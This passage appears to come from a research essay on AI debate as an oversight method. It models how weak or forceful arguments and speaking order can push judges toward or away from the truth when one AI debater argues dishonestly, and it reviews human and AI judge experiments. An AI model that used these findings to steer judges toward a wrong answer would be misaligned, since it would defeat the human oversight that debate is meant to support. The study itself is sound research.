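Bayes' rule shows how large this effect could be in a debate. Suppose a judge thinks a debater's answer has a 40 percent chance of being correct. Debaters with a correct answer have a strong argument 80 percent of the time, and those with a wrong answer have one 30 percent of the time. All of them also have a weak argument, which they use only if they don't have a strong one. The judge hears only a weak argument.

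That happens 20 percent of the time if the answer is correct and 70 percent of the time if it is wrong, so the judge's new belief should be

P(correct | weak) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16

The judge goes from 40 percent to 16. A strong argument would have raised the figure to 64.

In this example every debater has a weak argument, so hearing one is not evidence for either answer. Suppose instead that a debater with the correct answer is twice as likely to have one. The weak argument alone would then raise the judge's belief from 40 percent to 57. But the absence of a strong argument multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or two-sevenths, so the judge ends at 28 percent. For the judge to stay at 40 percent, a debater with the correct answer would have to be 3.5 times as likely to have a weak argument as a debater with a wrong answer.

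The result also depends on whether the judge expects debaters to use their best argument. Going back to the weak argument with no value of its own, the judge's belief changes as follows:

| How often debaters use a strong argument if they have one | Judge's belief after a weak argument |
|---|---|
| Always | 16% |
| Half the time | 32% |
| Never | 40% |

This boomerang involves no anger and no distortion of the debater's position. Unlike the boomerang in social judgment theory, it can't be avoided by taking a milder position, because the problem is the lack of good evidence. It might also help explain the boomerangs that Hovland, Janis and Kelley associated with weak arguments from disliked sources.

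### Two tests of the explanation

In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested whether people react to missing evidence this way. They gave 95 students at Cardiff University an application from a fictional pupil, James, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and gave a second rating. The weak reference mentioned only that he was punctual and tried to look smart.

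The remark that James was punctual lowered his ratings when it came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics for his final school exams. It had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term, presumably because the tutor wouldn't have known whether he was good at mathematics. It raised his ratings when the teacher praised his mathematical ability first. The remark's effect therefore depended on what the speaker should have known and had already said.

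Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee would be to leave out James's ability if he was a good mathematician, and if he wasn't. According to their theory, weak praise should backfire only if the referee is more likely to leave it out when James is a poor mathematician. Only four of the 62 students who read just the weak reference gave answers that didn't meet this condition, and none of the four lowered their rating. Four people are too few to prove much, but the students' answers also correlated moderately with their final ratings (r = 0.43).

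In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) designed a game that closely resembles a debate. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but the judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The contestants can choose their evidence but can't fake it, much like debaters with verified quotations.

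Barnett and colleagues first showed 723 participants an example set of sticks and asked which one each contestant would reveal. The participants then acted as judges. Some saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer." By itself, that stick slightly supports "longer," but if it is the longest one available, the average is probably less than five inches.

About two-thirds of the participants had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing weak evidence, these participants' average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The weak evidence had no effect on the other participants, whose average was 50.1. As in the table above, the boomerang depended on what the judge expected.

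The main weakness is that Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations instead of assigning them at random. They acknowledge that participants who expected the strongest evidence may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they paid attention. Their explanation also may not cover every case. Fernbach and colleagues' participants read the weak evidence as part of a question, with no advocate presenting it, so some may have focused on the small tax credit and forgotten other reasons to buy an electric car.

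Debate judges have good reason to expect each debater's best argument. In the science fiction debates, they know that both debaters have read the story and are trying to win. If a debater claims that a character is lying but quotes only an ambiguous remark, the judge can reasonably suspect that the story contains nothing better. So an honest debater takes a risk by saving its best quotation for a later round, especially if the judge might stop early.

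### Certainty from an AI debater

The advisers and witnesses in these experiments were all supposed to be human, and human confidence can be informative. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a 2025 review of how people judge others' memories, notes that confidence predicts the accuracy of eyewitness identifications relatively well under very good conditions, but seems to have only a modest effect on whether people believe the witness.

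An AI debater's certainty may be much less informative, because it depends on the system's instructions and training. Rahman and colleagues told both debaters to sound assertive. If both follow that instruction equally well, the debater with the wrong answer sounds as certain as the one with the right answer, so the judge should ignore the tone. In Sah and colleagues' study, participants who had no feedback took advisers' confidence into account, even though it was unrelated to accuracy.

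Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also had trouble telling which of an AI's claims were accurate. A tone of certainty may not be the main reason, since intense wording didn't explain the AI's persuasiveness.

### What an opponent can expose

A consultant has no opponent to point out when it overstates its case. This resembles Sah and colleagues' condition without feedback, in which people followed confident advisers whether or not the advisers were right. In a debate, the opponent benefits from exposing an overstatement and can do so before the judge decides. Debater B did this in the COVID-19 debate by attacking the claim about decades of antibody production.

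When an opponent catches a debater overstating its case, this can do more than cancel the effect of the debater's confidence. Suppose the judge thinks debaters with wrong answers get caught overstating twice as often as debaters with correct ones, because a wrong answer is harder to defend without exaggerating. If a debater gets caught, the judge's belief in its answer should then fall from 40 percent to 25 percent. An honest debater that exaggerates can therefore cause a boomerang, because the judge associates exaggeration with dishonest debaters.

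In these experiments, though, participants learned about errors from the experimenter and had no reason to doubt what they were told. An opponent in a debate is a less reliable source, because a dishonest debater can falsely accuse an honest one of exaggerating. Verified quotations help settle what a text contains, but they can't settle how much certainty the text justifies.

The accused debater can also reply. In Pozzi and Mazzarella's first experiment, support for the confident witness recovered from 22 to 63 percent once participants learned about the identical twin. An honest debater could similarly regain support by showing why its confidence was reasonable, but only if it gets another turn before the judge decides.

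The opponent's argument also affects what a judge infers from a weak one. In the calculation above, a weak argument lowered the judge's estimate from 40 percent to 16 percent. If the opponent's argument is also weak, the two inferences cancel and the estimate returns to 40 percent, provided that whether one debater has a strong argument doesn't otherwise affect whether the other does. A weak argument is most damaging when the other side has a strong one. Harris and colleagues describe experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) on legal and personal disputes, which found that people expected more from the second side's case after hearing a strong case from the first. A weak reply could then make them more confident that the first side was right.

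## How a boomerang would change the verdict in a two-sided debate

A judge in a debate hears two speakers, and anything that moves the judge away from one answer moves them toward the other. The threshold rule from social judgment theory describes only one speaker. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, found that most simulations in which people move away from distant opinions allow only one speaker at a time. Their general formula for several speakers combines the influence of each, and applying it to two debaters takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

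### A model with two debaters

Let x be the judge's credence in the correct answer, meaning the probability the judge gives it before the speeches. As before, the honest debater is 1 − x away from the judge and the dishonest debater x away. Let h be how far the honest debater draws the judge toward 1, and k how far the dishonest debater draws the judge toward 0. The new credence is

x′ = x + h − k

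with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The judge picks the correct answer if x′ is above 0.5. A boomerang means that h or k is negative.

Suppose first that there is no boomerang and that each debater closes a fixed share of the distance, with h = 0.5(1 − x) and k = 0.3x. The honest debater gets the larger share because debate is supposed to favor the truth. A judge who starts at 0.2 and one who starts at 0.8 end up here:

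0.2 + 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.54

0.8 + 0.10 − 0.24 = 0.66

Both verdicts are right. The judge at 0.8 becomes less sure after hearing a case for the other side, but not enough to change the verdict.

Now add a boomerang. The pulls stay the same up to a distance of 0.7, and beyond that a debater pushes the judge away by 0.1 times the distance. The honest debater is 0.8 away from the judge at 0.2, and the dishonest debater is 0.8 away from the judge at 0.8, so each judge now recoils from one of them:

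0.2 − 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.06

0.8 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.98

The judge who started out wrong stays wrong and is now almost certain.

The push is deliberately small because *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) describes boomerang shifts as generally smaller than shifts toward a speaker. Jager and Amblard (2004) instead gave the push and the pull the same strength in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*. If the honest debater's push were as strong as its pull, the judge at 0.2 would fall to 0.

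### Debate returns the verdict the judge brought

In this model, a boomerang strengthens what the judge already believed, almost regardless of which debater is speaking. Both speeches raise the credence of the judge who starts at 0.8, by 0.10 and 0.08, and both lower the credence of the judge who starts at 0.2.

Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, built a stronger version of the boomerang into their model of political campaigns, in which a message and its exact opposite have the same effect on a listener. They prove that competing campaigns in this model don't leave people with more varied opinions, as one might hope they would. If the two campaigns' messages are similar enough, the population splits into two opposite camps. They assumed the boomerang and did not measure it, and they acknowledge research in which exposure to conflicting views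 reduced polarization.

The hardening can also protect a judge who starts out right. Suppose the dishonest debater is the better speaker and moves the judge 0.5 of the way toward its position, while the honest debater manages only 0.3. Without a boomerang, the judge at 0.8 falls to 0.46 and gives the wrong verdict, but with one, the same judge rises to 0.94.

If half the judges start with a probability of 0.2 on the correct answer and half with 0.8, a boomerang leaves accuracy at 50 percent whichever debater is better. Without a boomerang, accuracy is 100 percent when the honest debater is better and zero when the dishonest one is. When the honest debater is better, the accuracy lost to a boomerang depends on how many judges start far on the wrong side. If 10 judges in 100 start at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, accuracy is 90 percent instead of 100. The judges who still get the answer wrong are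 all ones who started out mistaken, and debate is meant to correct them.

More rounds don't undo the harm from a boomerang. A second identical round moves the judge from 0.54 to 0.61 without a boomerang, but from 0.06 to 0 with one.

Strongly involved judges may move away from both debaters. Jager and Amblard modeled highly involved people as moving away from anyone whose position differed from theirs by more than 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 30% of the scale. With the equivalent threshold of 0.3 in the debate model, a judge at 0.4 moves 0.06 away from the honest debater and 0.04 away from the dishonest one, ending at 0.38. These shifts nearly cancel, so a boomerang in such a judge would be easy to miss.

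### If the debaters take turns

The model assumes that judges respond to both debaters by the same rule, that the debaters speak at the same time, and that a judge's credence works like a position in social judgment theory.

The assumption about credence is the most doubtful. Allahverdyan and Galstyan express the latitudes as ranges of a listener's own probability distribution. The latitude of acceptance contains 95.4 percent of the probability, noncommitment 4.3 percent and rejection 0.3 percent. By analogy, a judge who gives the correct answer a 20 percent chance doesn't reject it. Only judges who are practically certain that the answer is wrong would reject it, and their credence in it can hardly fall further.

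The effect of taking turns is easier to calculate. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work suggested that a debater who can read the opponent's speech first has an advantage. The model gives another reason to care about order. Take a judge who starts at 0.42, with the original pulls and a threshold of 0.7:

| Order of speeches | Final credence without a boomerang | Final credence with a boomerang |
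|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Dishonest debater first | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Honest debater first | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Without a boomerang, the debater who speaks last has an advantage, because each speech closes a fixed share of the distance between the judge and the speaker's position, and the opponent has just increased that distance. A boomerang can give the advantage to the first speaker instead. The dishonest debater speaks first and lowers the judge's position to 0.29, slightly more than 0.7 away from the honest debater's, which is far enough that the honest debater's speech pushes the judge further away.

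Speaking first decides the verdict in this way only for judges who start between 0.40 and 0.43. But if the dishonest debater always opens, the honest debater loses every judge who starts below 0.43, compared with only those below 0.30 when the speeches are simultaneous. A boomerang could therefore affect judges who began close to undecided. Simultaneous opening statements, which Michael and colleagues also used, reduce this risk.

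### What the data should show

If boomerangs are common, judges who start out wrong should become more confident in the wrong answer. That alone wouldn't prove a boomerang, because the dishonest debater is also pushing them toward that answer. The table shows a judge's final credence if the judge is persuaded by the more distant debater, ignores it or moves away from its position.

| Response to the more distant debater | Judge who starts at 0.2 | Judge who starts at 0.8 |
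|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Unmoved | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Pushed away | 0.06 | 0.98 |

A judge at 0.2 who ignores the honest debater still gives the wrong verdict and becomes surer of it. The persuaded judge and the one who recoils are 0.48 apart. Lost persuasion accounts for 0.40 of that gap, and the push away from the correct answer accounts for only 0.08. Because the verdict is wrong in both cases, a researcher can't tell from it whether the judge ignored the honest debater or recoiled.

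A better sign is that mistaken judges end up less confident in the correct answer after a debate than after hearing the dishonest debater alone. The dishonest debater alone would take a judge from 0.2 to 0.14. If adding the honest debater's speech takes the judge to 0.06, that speech did harm. Likewise, a judge at 0.8 would reach 0.90 after hearing only the honest debater, and should go higher still after also hearing the dishonest one.

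As with a single speaker, an average can hide a boomerang that affects only some judges. *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (2021) compares a fixed threshold for recoil with a rule under which recoil becomes gradually more likely as distance grows. If 30 percent of the judges at 0.2 recoil from the honest debater and the rest move toward it, their average still rises to 0.40. It falls below 0.2 only if more than 70 percent recoil.

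Rahman and colleagues used a measure with the same weakness. Their truth-aligned confidence shift compares judges' confidence before and after the debate, taking into account whether their answers were correct. Suppose confidence counts as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and ten judges start out wrong with a confidence of 60. Seven stay wrong and rise to 80, a shift of −20 each, while three switch to the right answer with a confidence of 40, a shift of +100 each. The average shift is +16, even though most of the judges became more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers should therefore also report how many mistaken judges became surer, and compare that with the number who become surer without hearing any arguments.

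Looking only at judges who were wrong both before and after the debate is misleading in a different way. That group excludes the judges whom the honest debater persuaded, leaving those it moved least. Their confidence in the wrong answer can rise even if the honest debater pushed nobody away.

A boomerang should also make accuracy depend more on a judge's prior belief. In the worked case without a boomerang, debate brings both judges to the correct answer and narrows the gap between their credences from 0.60 to 0.12. In the case with one, the judges remain divided and the gap widens from 0.60 to 0.92.

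The gap in accuracy could widen if judges react to arguments based on their general beliefs rather than their view of the specific claim. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, judges' general beliefs matched their first answers to the specific question only about 67 percent of the time, so some judges with a mistaken general belief started with the right answer. If the general belief is their anchor, the honest debater could push these judges from the right answer to the wrong one.

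### A direct test

Finding out whether forceful wording causes a boomerang requires an experiment that changes the wording and nothing else. The debaters' positions are fixed by their assignments, but experimenters can vary each debater's tone and stated certainty at random. They should do this separately for the honest and the dishonest debater, because the effects can offset each other. Suppose a debater causes the boomerang in the model only if it is forceful:

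| Who is forceful | Judge who starts at 0.2 | Judge who starts at 0.8 | Average credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Honest debater only | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Dishonest debater only | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Both debaters | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

If an experiment made both debaters forceful at once, average credence in the correct answer would drop from 0.60 to 0.52. The result would not show that the honest debater's forcefulness lowers credence by 0.24 while the dishonest debater's raises it by 0.16.

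Each debater's speech can be calm or heated, and hedged or certain, which gives four versions per debater and 16 possible debates on each claim. All four versions of a debater's speech should contain the same quotations and factual claims. Heat and certainty usually occur together, so the hardest version to write is heated but hedged, such as "I may be wrong about this, but the way my opponent treats this study is shameful." Independent readers could check that the versions differ only in tone and certainty. The speeches should also be written in advance, without rebuttals, because an opponent would attack an overconfident speech differently from a cautious one. Leaving out rebuttals makes the test less like a full debate, but it keeps the evidence the same across versions.

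Some judges should hear only the dishonest debater, in the same four versions, to show whether the honest debater's speech helps or harms. Others should read something irrelevant and answer twice, as a control group.

Carro and colleagues' experiment is a good template for the rest of the design. Each person judged only one debate, so one debate couldn't affect the next. Judges chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of speeches of at most 100 words each. A direct test should ask for a probability instead of a confidence rating, and should also measure the latitudes. A week before the debate, the same gap that Velez and Liu used, judges could mark which of nine positions, from "certainly false" to "certainly true," they find acceptable or objectionable.

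Experimenters can test social judgment theory itself by measuring judges' latitudes. Among judges who give the correct answer a 30 percent chance, some will mark "certainly true" as objectionable and others won't. The theory predicts a boomerang only in those who do. If both groups react alike to a heated speech, their reaction comes from the heat rather than their latitudes. Experimenters can't assign latitudes at random, though, so other differences between the groups might explain the result.

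### How many judges it would take

The number of judges depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages. For a test with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it is

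n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of judges per arm, meaning each of the two groups being compared, and p₁ and p₂ are their expected accuracies. If accuracy is 60 percent with calm speeches and 50 percent with heated ones, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 judges per arm. A common correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers of people raises this to about 405, so 400 is a reasonable target.

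| Difference from 50 percent accuracy | Judges per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,562 |
| 10 points | 385 |
| 15 points | 167 |
| 20 points | 91 |

Carro and colleagues had 92 judges in their main debate condition. A study with two groups of that size could reliably detect a 20-point difference, but would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a 10-point one.

The experiment needs 800 judges in total, not 400 for each of the 16 versions. If the judges are spread evenly over the versions, 400 hear a heated honest debater and 400 hear a calm one, and the same 800 also split evenly on each of the other three comparisons. If all four comparisons count equally, the experimenters need a stricter significance level to guard against chance findings, which raises the requirement to about 550 judges per arm. They could avoid this by naming the honest debater's tone as the main comparison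 in advance.

Two more groups of 400, one for the dishonest debater alone and one for the irrelevant text, bring the total to 1,600 people. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after exclusions. At that rate, the experimenters would have to recruit nearly 2,200 people to end up with 1,600.

Asking each judge to assess several debates is cheaper, but several verdicts from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. Naqvi and colleagues calculate the effective sample size by dividing the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of verdicts per person and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's verdicts are. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate sessions, an average of 8.8 per participant. If the ICC were 0.05, those sessions would be equivalent to about 322 independent verdicts.

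Most of the judges recruited should be ones who start out wrong, because the theory predicts that the honest debater's forcefulness will harm only them. If they make up half the sample, a 10-point effect on them and none on the rest averages to 5 points. Detecting that average would take nearly 3,100 judges for a single comparison of tone, against about 800 if all of them start out mistaken. Testing whether the effect differs between the two groups would also take nearly 3,100. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the estimated difference between two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, but here the difference is also twice as large as the average (10 points against 5).

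Psychologists often underestimate how many participants they need to detect an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the typical study had an 18 percent chance of detecting an interaction of ordinary size. A debate experiment that finds no significant difference between mistaken and correct judges may have been too small to detect one.

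Measuring judges' credence can reveal smaller effects than measuring their verdicts, because credence can change without crossing 50 percent. If final credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of debate with the dishonest debater alone would need about 155 judges per arm to detect the 8-point push in the model. Even with 400 judges per arm, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a real loss of 5 points.

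## What experiments with debate judges show

Debate experiments have had other aims, but several recorded what judges thought before and after the speeches. If boomerang effects are common, judges who start out wrong should rarely switch to the correct answer, and debate should widen the gap between them and judges who start out right.

### Judges with no opinion to defend

In the earliest experiments, judges answered reading-comprehension questions on which they had no settled views. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that a short exchange of arguments did not help them. Judges who had little reason to abstain were slightly less accurate with the arguments than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

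Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84 percent of the time in debate and 74 percent in consultancy, where dishonest consultants fooled them 40 percent of the time. With AI debaters, which judges rated as worse at answering their opponents, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78 percent of the time in debate and 80 percent in consultancy.

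In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) optimized AI debaters for persuasiveness, not accuracy, and judges became more accurate. Accuracy improved even when the AI model judging the debate was different from the one that had picked out the persuasive arguments. Human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy and were, if anything, underconfident. Arnesen and colleagues later found that training debaters to win raised their AI judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to win did not raise it.

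If learning to persuade had mainly made debaters more off-putting, accuracy should have fallen. But a debater optimized to win over judges will drop whatever repels most of them, so these experiments were unlikely to produce a boomerang on average. The judges also began near the middle, not far from either debater's position, which made this an easier test than one with committed judges.

### Debates about COVID-19

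Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges completed 448 consultancy sessions, and later 51 of them completed 448 debates. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions and debates.

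| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The published percentages imply that judges started with the wrong answer in 165 debates and switched to the right one in 74 of them (45 percent). Judges started with the right answer in the other 283 debates and switched to the wrong one in 43 (15 percent). Because some judges would have changed their answers anyway, the net gain of 31 correct answers is a better measure of debate's effect than either count alone.

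Skeptics gave up a wrong answer in 46 percent of debates and mainstream judges in 43 percent, so skeptics were no harder to correct. Social judgment theory would predict that skeptics are harder to correct if they are more ego-involved and the honest debater is attacking something they care about.

Rahman and colleagues recruited people with strong opinions about the pandemic, but many of the debates were probably about something else. One claim was that talking can produce droplets that hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes, and another was that men often have higher antibody levels than women. A person can distrust vaccines and have no stake in either. Skeptics also started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views hadn't put them much further from the truth.

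### When the only speaker disagrees

The consultancy sessions are closer to the situation social judgment theory describes. In 223 of them, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. Rahman and colleagues write that such disagreement "frequently triggers resistance," but judges switched to the consultant's answer in about 60 percent of these sessions. They switched 74.7 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 50.7 percent of the time when it was wrong.

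Accuracy fell in these sessions, from 62.8 to 58.7 percent, because the judges were too easily persuaded. Most judges started out right, so most of the consultants who opposed them defended a wrong answer. Consultants defending a wrong answer talked judges out of the right one 71 times, and consultants defending the right answer corrected a judge's mistake 62 times.

Skeptics resisted wrong consultants better than mainstream judges did, switching in 39 percent of sessions compared with 61 percent. Right consultants persuaded both groups about equally often (72 and 78 percent).

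The most useful check for a boomerang is whether mistaken judges do worse after hearing both sides than after hearing only the dishonest one. Comparing these sessions with the debates gives a rough version of that check. The table shows the share of judges who ended with the right answer.

| Judge's first answer | Heard only the wrong side | Heard both sides | Heard only the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
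| Wrong | 19% | 45% | 75% |
| Right | 49% | 85% | 90% |

In the top row, mistaken judges who also heard the honest side were right 26 points more often than those who heard only a wrong consultant. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, and somewhat more because the same people judged several claims. A boomerang effect strong enough to matter would have made the middle figure in that row the lowest. In the bottom row, correct judges who also heard the dishonest side were right slightly less often than those who heard only the honest side, although recoiling from the dishonest side should have made them firmer.

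This comparison has a serious weakness because Rahman and colleagues didn't assign people to debate or consultancy at random. They picked the 51 debate judges from the consultancy group for thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers, and those judges had already had practice. More thoughtful judges may be better at giving up a wrong answer. The two outer columns don't have this problem, since they come from the same judges in the same phase, and the gap between them is large. But the study had no group that heard no arguments, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from each side.

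### Judges who kept their answer

In 90 of the 223 sessions with an opposing consultant, the judge did not side with the consultant. The verdicts don't show whether the consultant weakened, strengthened or didn't change these judges' confidence.

A verdict can reveal a boomerang only if the judge already agrees with the speaker and then changes sides, and social judgment theory doesn't predict a boomerang in that case. In 31 of 225 sessions (14 percent), the judge gave up an answer after a consultant had argued for it. This was more common when the consultant was wrong (19 percent) than when it was right (10 percent), which would make sense if some judges noticed that the case for their own answer was weak. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain many of these switches.

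Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence ratings rose by 9.9 percent in debate and by 20.0 percent in consultancy. In 39 of the 48 consultancy sessions where a mainstream judge stayed wrong, the consultant had argued for the judge's own answer, so most of the increase in consultancy probably came from hearing agreement rather than from hardening against an opposing argument.

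The smaller rise in confidence after debate is harder to interpret, because these judges had also heard the dishonest debater agree with them. People may also feel surer about a question after spending 11 minutes on it. Debate raised confidence by 16.7 percent among skeptics who were right both times, so the effect was not limited to judges who were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a judge's confidence and the truth. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. A judge whose confidence in a wrong answer rises from 60 to 90 percent goes from 0.36 to 0.81, so widespread hardening should make the average much worse. In debate the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, while in consultancy it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Any hardening in the debates was therefore too rare or too slight to outweigh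 the improvement in other judgments.

### Correction rates by prior confidence

Judges who start out sure of a wrong answer are most at risk of a boomerang effect. This table shows how often judges changed sides, by initial confidence.

| Starting confidence | Wrong to right, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy | Right to wrong, debate | Right to wrong, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
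| 40–70 | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| 70–100 | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

In debate, judges who initially favored the wrong answer switched to the correct answer less often the more confident they were. This fits social judgment theory, but it also fits Bayes' rule, since the same evidence is less likely to raise a judge's confidence in the correct answer above 50 percent if it starts further below.

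The bottom row is the most relevant. If confidence works like a probability, these mistaken judges gave the correct answer a chance of 30 percent or less, which puts them 0.7 or more from the honest debater. In the earlier model with a boomerang, judges beyond that distance recoiled and none came round, whereas a third of these judges did. The other two-thirds may include some who recoiled, but also some who were partly persuaded or not persuaded at all.

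These confident judges corrected 41.9 percent of their mistakes in consultancy and 33.3 percent in debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all confidence levels, judges corrected almost the same share of mistakes under the two protocols (46 and 45 percent). Debate's advantage came from judges abandoning right answers less often, in 15 percent of debates compared with 31 percent of consultancy sessions.

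### Mistaken beliefs about science and technology

Carro and colleagues assigned each person to a single session, which avoids the problem of practiced judges. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides of questions about ten developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. The study included 507 people across five experiments, but the main debate result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy among the 80 people in consultancy barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

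The appendix separates judges with a correct general belief about the topic from those with a mistaken one. Accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among the 47 judges with a correct belief, and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among the 45 with a mistaken belief. Thirteen of those 45 switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and two switched from right to wrong.

In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and judged it alone before discussing it with others. Adding those judgments gives a larger sample:

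| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 | 14 |
| Mistaken | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 | 11 |

The gap between the two groups narrowed from 37 points to 26. If the boomerang effect were common, the gap should have widened. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, the honest debater also persuaded similar shares of those with a mistaken general belief (33 percent) and those with a correct one (38 percent).

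One result is consistent with a boomerang effect. Of the 40 judges who had a mistaken general belief but started with the right answer to the specific question, 11 (28 percent) abandoned it, compared with 12 percent of those with a correct general belief. The honest debater may have pushed some of those 11 away. A simpler explanation is that the dishonest debater argued from a belief they already held, which made its case more convincing. Some had probably also guessed their initial answer. With so few judges, the difference is barely statistically significant.

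In a separate experiment, Carro and colleagues asked judges a second, different question on the same topic after the debate. If the debate had entrenched judges' mistaken general beliefs, those judges should have done badly on it. The 48 judges with mistaken beliefs answered the first question correctly 31 percent of the time and the second 48 percent of the time, though overall accuracy on the second question was not significantly better than chance.

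As in the COVID-19 study, the confidence data are incomplete. Judges with mistaken beliefs became more confident on average, from 61 to 70 in the main debate experiment, but the published figures don't separate those who stayed wrong from those who changed their minds. However, across the debate and deliberation experiments, 75 percent of verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more were right, compared with 61 percent of all verdicts. If many mistaken judges had become nearly certain of their wrong answers, the most confident verdicts should have been among the least reliable.

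Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics, such as whether anyone has made a working quantum computer, because they wanted to study weak prior beliefs. Few people build their identity around beliefs like these. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether distance alone causes a boomerang, but it provides little evidence about whether distance does so in people with strong commitments.

### What samples of this size can miss

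Taken alone, a split of 13 to 2 among the 45 judges with mistaken beliefs would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But Carro and colleagues made many comparisons, and after they corrected for this, the improvement in that group was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.163). The improvement among all 92 judges was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

A study with 45 judges can reliably detect only large changes. If about a third of judges switch one way or the other, as they did here, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a net change of about 23 percentage points, but only about a 20 percent chance of detecting one of 10 points. The observed gain of 24 points has a margin of error of about 15 points. Even with the combined group of 143 judges, the net change would have to be about 13 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

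Comparing debate with consultancy is even harder. Judges who started with mistaken beliefs were right after the session 44 percent of the time in debate and 34 percent in consultancy. With 45 people in one group and 32 in the other, only a difference of roughly 32 points or more would show up reliably.

These figures make it unlikely that most mistaken judges react against the honest debater. They don't rule out a boomerang effect in one out of ten judges, particularly if it only makes a judge surer of an answer they would have given anyway.

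### AI judges with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues also used AI judges, and some of those results look much more like a boomerang effect. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so the researchers assigned them beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a task. Each model judged 198 debates with a correct general belief and 198 with a mistaken one. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

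| AI judge | Assigned a correct belief | Assigned a mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate helped judges based on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 when they started with a correct belief and harmed them when they started with a mistaken one. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.50 and 0.13), though its results moved in the same directions in seven further sets of experiments with several judges, some of which also included other models. The drop for mistaken GPT-5.2 judges was clearly significant, but mistaken judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved.

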